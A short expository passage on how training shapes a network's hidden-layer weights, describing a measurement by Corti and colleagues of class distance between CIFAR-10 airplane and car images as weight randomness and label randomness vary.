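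Training shifts a network's hidden weights by an amount that depends on the data, and those weights become correlated. Corti and colleagues calculated the distance between two classes in the hidden layer, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars. As they varied the amount of randomness in the trained weights, the distance rose to a peak and then fell. With random labels, the peak almost disappeared. By this measure the network learns features, but the distance doesn't show which properties of airplanes and cars the network responds to.
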